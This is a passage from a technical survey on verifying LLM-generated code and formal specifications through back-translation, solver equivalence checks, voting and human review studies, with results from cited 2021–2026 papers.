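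The training had rewarded this behaviour. Each English sentence was the correct answer for about 20 translations, so the model could partly memorize it. The translations also differed in style, and in 40% of the training pairs whose English contained an obligation such as "must", the translation contained none. The model therefore learned to use "must" in instructions from these manuals, even when the source text had no equivalent. It made these repairs despite being prompted to translate exactly and correct nothing. Skorobogat and colleagues observed that models keep errors when told to translate faithfully, but this may not hold for models trained this way.

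The quality scores didn't reveal the problem because they measure similarity to the official English, and a sentence that repairs an error is closer to that English than one that preserves it. Most of the improvement came from passages close to the training manuals. On unfamiliar passages, another model rated 80.5% of the untrained model's back-translations as having the same meaning as the English, but only 67.8% of the trained model's.

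Oksanen also trained the same model as a direct checker, which read the English and the translation together and reported any difference. With conditions again left out, detection rose from 22% to 90%. The untrained model could barely do the task, so most of this gain came from learning to do it at all. Still, the contrast with the back-translator makes sense, because the checker was rewarded for reporting a difference and the back-translator for producing the expected English.

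The checker missed every change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N", a unit of force. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error, though it also flagged harmless changes such as a different thousands separator. The checker did much worse on real Finnish translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered passages, and 19 of those 20 had the same meaning as the English.

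The study tested one small model on one manufacturer's manuals, so its percentages don't carry over to larger models or to code. But a similar problem could occur with code. A model that learns to describe programs from well-documented examples will have seen many functions called `remove_front`, nearly all of which removed the front element. If its training rewards the expected description, it may describe a faulty function the same way. Its scores on correct code wouldn't reveal this, so testing for it requires planting errors, as Oksanen did, and checking whether the model's descriptions include them.

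### Comparing the two texts

Even when the back-translation is accurate, someone has to compare it with the request. The shopkeeper can do this herself because both texts are in English, but people don't always notice differences. Automatic comparisons fail in several ways.

Counting shared words is the crudest way to compare the back-translation with the original. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini translate written conditions into logic and back, then scored the overlap between the two English texts out of 100. Formulas scoring at least 90 were equivalent to the reference formula in 98.3% of cases, compared with 54.1% of those scoring below 70. But keeping only the formulas that scored at least 75, about two-thirds of the total, did not improve the solver's accuracy, which stayed at about 94%. The solver only had to decide whether all the conditions could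 hold together, and a wrong formula can still give the right answer to that question. Word counts also ignore order, so they can't distinguish "Write to November's customers, not December's" from "Write to December's customers, not November's".

A language model can compare meaning, but it may treat an important difference as stylistic. In Oksanen's study, a model that compared the English texts judged most pairs of "must" and "should" to mean the same. It agreed with Oksanen's own reading on only 44% of weakened obligations. Detection even rose by 4 percentage points after the training when measured by the model's verdicts, so anyone relying on them would have missed the study's main finding.

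A judge can also be too sensitive. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, first asked a model whether the back-translation and the request were equivalent, but it flagged mere differences in wording. Their system, Monty, instead has the model split both texts into clauses. The model checks whether each clause of the request appears in the back-translation, to find omissions, and whether each clause of the back-translation appears in the request, to find additions. It then gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty averages eight such scores.

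In one example, a Java method inserts an element into a list, and the request is that if the position is valid, the element will be there afterwards. One candidate specification covered only positions less than the size of the list, which left out inserting at the end. A list with three elements has positions 0 to 2, but inserting at position 3 is also valid. The plain-language description of the candidate repeated the words "less than the list size", so the judge identified the missing case and the candidate scored 0.525, below the threshold of 0.6.

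Another faulty candidate also got a perfect score. According to its description, the element at that position "equals the inserted element", as requested. But the code for this comparison can crash if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. The English description doesn't show this problem because people who say that two things are equal don't normally add what happens if one is missing. Monty caught the fault by running the candidate on generated inputs.

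On the main set of 416 tasks, with a fairly small model, 91.6% of the specifications that Monty returned were correct, compared with 75.0% of the model's first answers. This improvement came almost entirely from withholding doubtful answers, since the number of correct specifications rose only from 312 to 315. The generated tests and a simulated user who settled some of the close cases also contributed.

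Liu and colleagues also measured the comparison on its own, by how often a correct specification scored higher than a faulty one. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing clause by clause reached 65.9%. A simple back-translation reached 61.0%, slightly less than the 62.2% for a judge that looked at the request and the specification directly. This result agrees better with Yu and colleagues' than with claimcheck's, and here too the faulty specifications were a model's own mistakes.

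Checking each clause separately may matter more than back-translating. Yu and colleagues had a model split each mathematical problem into its premises and conclusions and compare each one with the Lean text, without a back-translation. A single major mismatch reduced the score to zero. This method reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for judging the problem as a whole and 0.65 for back-translation. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) retested the method with a newer model and different problems. The method's agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.766, compared with 0.603 for an ordinary judge.

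Checking the description for additions to the request works less well when the target is a program. A program has to specify many details that the request left open, such as how to break ties and which time zone to use, so a complete description of it will always include details missing from the request. A judge will reject every program if it objects to all of these additions, but if it ignores them it will miss harmful ones, such as deleting the customer file.

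### Starting from the code

A round trip can also begin with code. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) removed part of a program, had a model describe the missing code in at most 128 characters, and asked the same model to rewrite the code from that description. They checked the new code with the program's existing tests, so nobody had to compare two English texts. They repeated this with many descriptions and rewrites, and the score is the fraction of rewrites that passed.

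Seven models' round-trip scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, correlated at 0.96 with their ordinary scores on the test, so the method can rank coding models without human-written descriptions.

But a round trip can succeed even if the description is useless, because the surrounding code may make the missing part obvious. Allamanis and colleagues measured how much the description contributed by replacing it with "TODO: Implement." and subtracting the resulting score from the original. For Gemini Nano 2, the round-trip score was 18.9%, but the description accounted for only 3.7 percentage points, so in most of its successes the model would have written working code without the description. For the best model, DeepSeek-Coder, the description accounted for 30.4 of 40.2 points.

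The same subtraction would be useful for checking a single translation. If a judge accepts a program as readily with an empty description as with a real one, its approval doesn't depend on what the description says about the program. A description that just recites the code would reproduce it perfectly when translated back, but the shopkeeper couldn't read it. Translating a description of her program back into code also wouldn't show whether the first program was what she wanted, because both programs could contain the same misreading.

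### When a back-translation is evidence

A matching back-translation supports a program only to the extent that a faulty program would have failed to match. The strength of this evidence is the chance of a match for a faithful translation divided by the chance of a match for a faulty one. If the ratio is 1, a match is no evidence either way. For claimcheck on Dafny, the ratio is 91.7 / 5.5, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the specification is faithful by about 17.

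The ratio can be very different for a particular kind of error. Oksanen's untrained model restored the original "must" in 3% of the sentences with a weakened obligation, and the trained model in 62%. Even if every correct sentence had come back perfectly, a match on "must" would have multiplied the odds that the obligation was intact by at most 33 before training and 1.6 after it. The trained model's English was closer to the official text, but its agreement on whether something was compulsory gave almost no evidence that the translation had preserved the obligation.

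Before relying on a back-translation, one should test it on mutants, which are programs deliberately given the kinds of errors that would do harm in that field. For the shop, these might be a program that keeps the last copy of a customer number instead of the first, or one that includes customers who ordered in either month instead of both. If the descriptions of the mutants read the same as the description of the correct program, a match with the request is weak evidence that the program is correct. The describer should not see the request, or any comments and names that repeat it. It should also be told to include a worked example and the unusual cases, such as empty lists and ties, because ordinary English descriptions tend to leave these out.

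Making use of a mismatch takes less preparation. It means that either the program or its description is wrong, and running the program on one well-chosen input will often show which.

A good description can help someone who knows the intent catch an error that a judge with only the request would miss. Suppose the describer reports that the program "keeps the first copy of each number and drops later ones". A judge that has only the request "remove the duplicates" should accept this, since it is a reasonable reading. The shopkeeper, who wanted to write only to people who had ordered once, would see immediately that it is the wrong reading.

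## Comparing independent translations with a solver

Comparing a description with a request takes judgement, and both people and models get it wrong. Two formal specifications are easier to compare, because a solver (a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true) can often prove that they mean the same thing or find a case where they differ. If a model translates a request into a formal specification twice, a solver can check one translation against the other.

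### How a solver finds a difference

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model translate safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One requirement gave a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the translations disagreed about whether the limits themselves were allowed. In simplified notation, two of them were:

`A: 33 < temperature and temperature < 40`

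`B: 33 <= temperature and temperature <= 40`

The solver first looks for a temperature that A allows and B forbids, and finds none. It then looks for one that B allows and A forbids, and finds 33. The two specifications therefore differ, and A is stronger. The value 33 is analogous to a distinguishing input for two programs. If both searches had found nothing, they would have proved A and B equivalent for every possible temperature. In symbols, A and B are equivalent exactly when no values make ¬(A ↔ B) true.

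The solver sometimes runs out of time and returns "unknown", more often for conditions on every element of a list than for simple ranges. The two translations must also use the same terms, chosen in advance, because a solver treats `november_order(c)` and `ordered_in(c, november)` as unrelated.

### A round trip that ends in logic

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, combined this comparison with back-translation:

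1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
3. The model translates that English into a second formula without seeing the first.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are, the rule passes.
5. If not, a model reads all four texts and names the first step that changed the meaning.
6. The system repairs that step, redoes any later ones and compares again, up to three times.

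They tried this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from its wildlife law, using a vocabulary of close to 200 terms.

| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at the diagnosis. It placed the fault in the first step 83% of the time for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, largely because it was instructed to examine that step first. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final figures rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

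These increases overstate how much the formulas improved. Repairing the second or third step changes only the English description or the second formula, but the user will rely on the first formula. Claude traced the failure to the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules, so most of its repairs left the original formula unchanged. If the diagnoses behind those repairs were right, the failures were false alarms. A small human check also suggests that false alarms were common. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. The researcher considered 21 fully faithful, including 8 of the 11 that the solver had failed and 13 of the 14 that it had passed. The other four each had one detail wrong.

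As a separate test, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each rule with its English description, using a small language model trained to classify whether one text implies another. They counted a rule as drifted if the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the solver's check as among those that passed. Still, about 16% of the passing rules had drifted across all repair methods. This figure doesn't measure how many formulas were wrong, because the small model was not given the formulas and is unreliable on legal prose.

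### What agreement leaves untested

Let x be the request, y the first formula, x′ the description and y′ the second formula. If the second step is perfect, x′ means exactly what y means, and if the third is also perfect, y′ means exactly what x′ means. Then y′ is equivalent to y, whether or not y means what x means.

Suppose the shopkeeper asks for the customers who ordered in both November and December, but the first formula lists those who ordered in either month. An accurate description of that formula would be "everyone who ordered in November, in December or in both". An accurate translation of the description gives the same wrong formula, and the solver proves the two equivalent. The shopkeeper would spot the mistake by comparing the description with her request, as claimcheck's judge does, but the solver compares only the formulas.

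If the second and third steps are perfect, a faulty formula is as likely to pass as a faithful one, so agreement is no evidence that the first step was correct. A better model makes fewer mistakes in the first step, but the check is also less likely to catch those that remain. In Hall and Eiers' study, all 64 dialysis requirements passed a similar round trip. If a formula had wrongly excluded 33°C, an accurate description would have excluded it too, and the second formula would have repeated the error.

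*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured how often this happens. It made single changes to correct formulas, such as reversing an "if … then" or removing a "not", and ran a round trip on both versions. On one set of sentences from logic puzzles, the round trip accepted 90% of the correct formulas and 78% of the altered ones. On another, it accepted 94% and 84%. An acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a formula was faithful by less than 1.2, compared with about 17 for claimcheck on Dafny. On a third set, with longer sentences, the round trip rejected nearly all formulas, both correct and altered. The models were small. Larger ones would probably reject fewer correct formulas, but by the argument above they should also accept more of the altered ones.

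Drift was already more common among the Texas rules that failed before any repair, at 24.1% against 15.1%, so the repairs did not create the gap. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that some rules are hard to translate at every step. The rules that no repair fixed often had nested conditions, exceptions or thresholds that depended on something else, and any of these could cause mistakes in both directions.

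Suppose, as an invented example, that half the rules are easy and half are hard. The first translation is wrong for 4% of the easy rules and 30% of the hard ones. The round trip passes 90% of the easy rules and 50% of the hard ones, whether or not the first translation was right. Then about 13% of the formulas that pass are wrong, compared with about 26% of those that fail. A failure is a useful warning here only because it suggests that the rule is hard. If we already know whether a rule is easy or hard, the result gives no further evidence about whether its first translation was right.

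### Counting votes

A second translation tests the first only if it is made directly from the request. The simplest method is to have a model translate the request many times, use a solver to group the equivalent results, and choose the largest group. This works well if the model's mistakes differ from one translation to the next, because the wrong translations then fall into separate groups.

Independent translations often share the same mistake, so a majority vote can pick a wrong one. Dai and colleagues collected 30 specifications for HumanEval/135, the task of finding the last drop in a list. The most common one, which appeared 8 times, wrongly allowed −1 in every case, while the correct one appeared only 5 times. Collecting more specifications would not help. At the same rates, 300 would include about 80 with this mistake and 50 correct ones, so the wrong group would win almost every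 time.

Correlated errors are again the problem. If three translations are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all go wrong on the same requests, that rate rises to 10%, and a majority vote is no more accurate than a single translation.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

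The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Programmers made one shared mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

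Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not think the specification was to blame. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Their combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Changing the model or the programming language often made no difference. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always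 the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still helped by removing mistakes that only one program made, but it left those that several shared. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, though one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Ranking translations by strength

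A solver can also determine which of two specifications is stronger, which is information that a vote ignores. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses this comparison for security rules at Amazon Web Services. For example, a model might translate "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" as requiring any valid credentials, a secure connection on which both sides show certificates, or that connection plus a signed token. The solver can put these in order because every request that meets a stricter version also meets the looser ones.

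The method starts from the strictest translations that satisfy the statement and moves towards looser ones. At each step, it asks a model whether the extra cases the looser version allows still satisfy the statement. If the model wrongly answers "no", the rule stays stricter than necessary. Only a wrong "yes" can allow something the user wanted to forbid.

Experts judged the selected rule safe to enforce in all 20 cases they examined, whereas a vote chose a rule that was too weak in 5 of them. Without the ordering, when the same model judged each candidate separately, it also chose an unsafe rule in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. The sample is small, and Acar and Goldweber found at least three selections that were too weak among 152 further statements. The method still depends on the model's reading of the English, but each question is narrower and one kind of mistake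 does little harm.

### Making the second translation different

Dai and colleagues tried to reduce the shared errors themselves by making the model translate the same request into two different formal languages. They build the languages separately for each task:

1. A model writes ten specifications of the task in ordinary logic. Some or all of them may be wrong.
2. An algorithm cuts each specification into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from one way of cutting become the vocabulary of the first language, and those from the other become the vocabulary of the second.
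3. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten specifications but never with the same structure.
4. The model writes ten new specifications in each language. The system accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

For example, one of the shopkeeper's conditions might be "if a customer is on the mailing list, the customer ordered in both months". The first language could express this with two pieces, "if a customer is on the mailing list, then …" and "the customer ordered in both months". The second could need three, "if … then …", "a customer is on the mailing list" and "the customer ordered in both months".

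The idea is that a model that tends to write a certain wrong formula can't construct it the same way in both languages, so it has to work out the meaning again and may not repeat the mistake. Dai and colleagues were inspired by the hypothesis that language shapes human thought. That hypothesis is disputed, so their experiments are a better reason to trust the method than the analogy to human thought.

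They tested it on short Python tasks and harder competition problems. The models were GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter run both with and without extended reasoning. In the table, a specification is "correct" if it rejected no correct output, provably accepted at least 80% of the correct outputs tested, and rejected every faulty program. The correctness figures are averages over the three model settings.

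| Method | Short tasks: accepted specifications that were correct | Short tasks covered | Competition problems: accepted specifications that were correct | Competition problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36% | – | 21% | – |
| Round trip | 55% | 65% | 29% | 52% |
| Vote | 58% | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Paired languages | 67% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

Pairing languages worked best, but a third of the specifications it accepted for short tasks were still not correct, as were more than 40% of those for competition problems. Many of these errors were less harmful. With Qwen on the competition problems, every accepted specification that passed the test on correct outputs also rejected every faulty program. For the rest, either the specification forbade a correct output or the solver could not confirm that it allowed enough correct outputs.

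Coverage is low partly because the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the short tasks and 13% of the competition problems. The vote and the round trip accepted a specification for far more tasks than that, so they must have accepted many wrong ones. Still, a method that gives no answer to nine out of ten hard requests is of little use to the shopkeeper by itself.

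Using two languages reduced shared errors only modestly. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share wrong in exactly the same way fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on the short tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the competition problems. The versions in both languages come from the same ten specifications, and in most of the cases where the system accepted a wrong answer, none of the ten was right. Some of the gain over voting may come from the system being stricter about what it accepts.

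A further experiment partly supports the design. When the researchers built each language from a different half of the specifications, without requiring their structures to differ, the share of accepted translations that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms. But this version also did not require both languages to be able to express every specification, so the fall can't be attributed to structure alone.

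Clark and Katz used no language model for the second translation. Their system derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-written grammar of English, and a solver checks whether the model's formula matches any of them. The system caught all of the single changes that the round trip had mostly missed. When the researchers used it to screen the input to an automatic reasoner, every answer the reasoner gave was correct, but the reasoner answered only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

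Those benchmarks consist mainly of simple, regular sentences, and the system needs special rules for each subject area. It also accepts meanings that are grammatically possible but unlikely. For a sentence like "Some letters were not sent", it could approve a formula that means no letters were sent. And a grammar can't supply what a request leaves out, such as whether 17 and 017 are the same customer.

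### When the disagreement is the user's to settle

Two translations can differ without either being wrong. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it (such as "bca" for "abc"), appears inside another word. The task doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. Dai and colleagues got 22 usable specifications by translating it directly. Thirteen agreed that the answer should be yes, two agreed that it should be no, and the other seven differed from all of these and from one another. A vote would have selected yes, and the user would not have learned that the task left this case open.

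With the paired languages, 8 of the 10 specifications in one language required the answer to be no, while all 10 in the other required yes. Either language alone would have made the answer seem clear, and only the conflict between them showed that the description had a gap. The researchers found this case while inspecting results by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method finds such gaps. The answer would matter to the shopkeeper if she searched for customers by part of their name, left the box empty and then deleted the results, because the program could have listed everybody or nobody.

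Hall and Eiers looked for such gaps systematically by having a model translate each of their 64 dialysis requirements five times. For 12 requirements, the solver found that the translations were not all equivalent. The system then gave a model the values on which they differed, such as 33°C, and had it reword the requirement until all the translations agreed, which worked in all 12 cases. But the model could have chosen the wrong reading when it clarified the text, so the system shows the new wording to a person, who has to know whether the machine may run at exactly 33°C.

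## How well people judge a translation they cannot read

Hall and Eiers leave the question about 33°C to a person, and many of the other checks also end with someone reading a text and accepting or rejecting it. The most direct evidence of how well people do this comes from machine translation between human languages, where users, like the shopkeeper, know what they meant but can't read the result.

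### More confidence in the same translation

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write messages in Czech or Estonian for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. They typed each message in English, saw the machine translation, and could reword their English until they were satisfied. For each message, the researchers randomly switched three aids on or off: a back-translation, red highlighting on words the system had probably translated badly, and suggested paraphrases. Participants rated their confidence in each translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers later rated its quality.

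Back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points but made no significant difference to quality. Across all conditions, confidence and quality correlated at only 0.14. The translations already averaged 4.2 out of 5, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified, and quality had little room to improve.

Rewording helped less than participants might have thought. When they revised a message with only a back-translation to guide them, the translation matched their English better, by 0.33 points, but their English matched the original message less well, by 0.24 points. The net gain was small and not significant. Zouhar and colleagues caution that the raters may have marked down harmless changes. Still, the shopkeeper could make the same mistake. She might adjust her request until it matches the description of the program, and end up asking for something other than what she wanted.

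Speed may have affected confidence too. One of the Czech systems was a faster imitation of the best one. Native speakers rated its translations 4.19 on average, compared with 4.33 for the best system's, but the participants were about equally confident in both.

### Deciding whether to use a translation

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, gave 65 physicians the simpler task of deciding whether to hand a translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. The physicians, who knew no Chinese, read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations and first decided on each one without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw a label from an automatic quality model, which rated the translation as keeping all, most or only some of the meaning.

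The group with the labels made better decisions overall, weighted by confidence, but the group with the back-translations caught more of the errors that could seriously harm a patient. Three bilingual physicians had rated nine of the translations as at least a moderate clinical risk, and the quality model labelled seven of them as keeping all or most of the meaning.

A translation can keep most of the meaning and still be dangerous. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru et al., 2022) cites an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient has spoken to a doctor, but the Chinese translation said to keep taking it. A doctor who read "keep taking" in a back-translation would probably notice the error at once, because she knows what the medicine does.

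Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour, first without help and then with one of these aids:

- **Error highlights** marked suspect words in the Spanish.
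- **A model's explanation** assessed the translation in one or two English sentences.
- **A back-translation** showed the Spanish text in English again.
- **A question-and-answer table** listed questions about the English original, each with two answers, one from the original and one from the back-translation. Answers that agreed were orange and answers that differed were blue.

Bilingual annotators judged half the translations safe to share. Most of the others contained errors the researchers had planted, such as a changed or missing detail.

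| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations approved | Faulty translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

The last two columns give the results with the aid. Without it, participants approved 73.3% of the good translations and rejected 50.9% of the faulty ones, so they caught faults about as often as they would have by guessing.

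People given tables made the most correct decisions, but they had also started with the highest accuracy. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 points against 10.6), and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups was not significant. Neither this study nor the one with physicians had a group that judged the translations a second time without an aid, so reconsideration alone may account for part of every gain. Even with a table, people approved nearly a third of the faulty translations.

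Ki and colleagues also measured over-reliance (following an AI system when it is wrong) by counting how often participants changed a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the aid. This happened in 13.3% of decisions with explanations and 10.0% with highlights, compared with 7.8% with tables and 7.2% with back-translations. The direct verdicts therefore misled people more often, but mostly by causing false alarms. Of the 48 correct decisions that people reversed after reading an explanation, 31 had been to approve a good translation. The more dangerous change, from rejecting a faulty translation to approving it, was about equally common with explanations (17 cases), back-translations (16) and highlights (16), and slightly less common with tables (12).

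### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies measured different things. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final translation, which participants could improve only by rewording the English. A back-translation can reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. In the other two studies, participants only had to approve or reject a translation, so spotting the problem was enough. About half the translations in those two studies were faulty, whereas most in Zouhar and colleagues' study were good.

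The physicians' results also depend on the scoring method. A quality label summarizes the whole sentence, so it helps with the average decision. It helps less with the rare dangerous error, because the label's author doesn't know which word the patient's safety depends on. A reader who knows the subject can identify that word if she can see what the translation means.

People who see no aid often don't know how to begin judging a translation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. They read her messages in Spanish with an English translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. In one message she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English began "Write letters and signs".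 One picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed a wall of handwritten sticky notes.

Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but were no less confident. Those with no Spanish also missed errors that were visible in the English alone, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations more because they had no way to assess them than because they believed them. After losing points because of a mistranslation, more people tried to compare the two texts, but this didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish.

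The task was a game with nothing at stake, and the visitors were reading somebody else's message. A person who asks for a program is in a better position to judge the result, since she can at least read the request. But she too may accept a result just because she can't think of a way to check it.

### When the description is accurate and the reader still misses the fault

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether people can judge a program from a description in English. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. A language model wrote and ran code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company. The participants saw only an English account of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected by hand so that it described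 the code accurately.

Conditions favoured careful reading. A notice on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, participants first had to restate its method in their own words, and the three who did best received a bonus. Even so, participants did not consistently notice any of the faults in the eight analyses, and every participant missed some of the faults that could have led to a bad business decision.

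Spotting many of these faults required no technical knowledge. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The analysis tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Another task asked why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates. The analysis ignored holidays, and most participants missed the omission even though they worked in marketing. Nobody objected when the AI limited its advertising plans to amounts the company had spent before.

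The participants could find technical faults, and 72% of the faults they reported involved technical content. But they often commented on the general approach instead of examining each step, and they noticed wrong statements more readily than missing ones. Some asked for charts or concrete forecasts because they found statistical measures unconvincing. Virk and Liu conclude that people have trouble applying what they know about their own field in an unfamiliar technical setting.

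A second survey, with 18 people, tested two changes to the descriptions. Splitting the method into separate steps helped with the price question, where eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When the researchers also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most faults, though usually not the ones the alternatives pointed to. The alternatives may have encouraged people to think more critically generally, but groups of nine are too small to confirm this.

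The model, Llama 3.1, is old, and a newer one would make different mistakes. People's difficulty in reading the descriptions is less likely to have gone away. The experiment is a back-translation test in which the description is accurate by design, so whenever people missed a fault, they had failed to compare the description with the task.

### Verifiable literate programming

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, try to make that comparison easier. Literate programming is an older idea, in which programmers write an explanation for human readers alongside the code. Here the explanation comes from the code itself:

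1. A model writes a Python program. Fixed rules then turn it into restricted English, with a grammar that allows only one reading of each sentence. A typical line, about a collection of documents, ends with `extract keywords from document and append to kw_list`.
2. Some code would be unreadable if the rules translated it literally, such as a call to a library function. For these parts a model writes a short phrase, but the rules still determine what goes in and where the result goes. Instead of listing the steps of a complicated algorithm, the document can give properties that its output must have.
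3. A model links each requirement in the request to the matching lines of the document. It looks for missing steps, additional steps, wrong values and choices that the request left open.
4. The user sees the suspicious lines, each with a question. She can accept the suggested correction, keep the line as it is or explain what she wants. The system changes the code and translates it again.
5. When she has approved the document, a tool searches for inputs on which the program would violate the approved properties. A model also checks that the code uses its library functions correctly.

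The fixed rules produce a description of what the code does, whereas a model might describe what the code was supposed to do. But the document keeps the program's variable names, so a list called `repeat_customers` will have that name in the English even if it contains every customer.

Before building the system, Yuan and colleagues examined about 400 bugs in programs written by two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Programmers judged that 82–83% of the bugs would be recognizable in such a document without any knowledge of Python. For most of those, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The programmers were assessing what the document contains, so the percentage doesn't measure how many bugs a non-programmer would notice.

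The main evaluation has a similar limit, because another language model played the user and had the reference solution when it answered the questions. Real users don't know the right answer in technical form, and Virk and Liu's participants struggled without that knowledge. With the simulated user, the share of programs that passed every test on two sets of tasks rose from between 28.7% and 73.2%, depending on the model and the tasks, to between 65.4% and 93.5%.

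Eight real people also tried the system, four with professional programming experience and four with little. Each worked on eight tasks that the model's first program had failed. They used the system for some tasks and three others, including TiCoder and ClarifyGPT, for the rest, so each system had only 16 trials. The share of programs that ended up correct with the new system was between the simulated user's results for the two models tested. Participants rated it best for finding faults and understanding the code, and they felt most confident about using its results. It slowed them down on short tasks.

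Much of the benefit seems to come from directing the user's attention. On the harder general programming tasks, with GPT-5.4 and a simulated user, 91.9% of the programs passed, but only 72.3% passed when the researchers removed the links between the request and the document. However, the user can miss a misreading if the model doesn't ask about it. Asking about more lines also takes more of the user's time. With GPT-5.4, the system asked an average of 9 questions about each general programming task and 86 about each finance task, which is more than most people would answer carefully.

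### Knowing that code may be wrong

Whether people check at all is a separate problem. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program to an AI system, judges the code mainly by running it, and asks for changes when something looks wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way. A third had no programming background, a third were novices and a third were professional developers.

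The groups tended to agree that the code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and they did not differ significantly in how strongly they believed that it "looks correct but hides deeper problems". They did differ in how they handled the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked it before using it, while the non-programmers were the only group in which some people said they never checked it. Non-programmers were also more likely to ask the AI for another version instead of looking for the error, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

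Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception-action gap. It suggests that warning people about mistakes in AI-written code will achieve little by itself, and Virk and Liu's warnings weren't enough either. The differences between the groups disappeared once the analysis accounted for how long people had used these tools and how much they coded with and without them. People who wrote more code without AI also checked AI code more often.

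These are reports of behaviour rather than observations, and people may mean different things by "checking". A professional may read the code, while someone who can't may click through the finished program. Clicking through is useful, but it can miss a misreading that shows only on certain inputs.

### Judging what a specification allows

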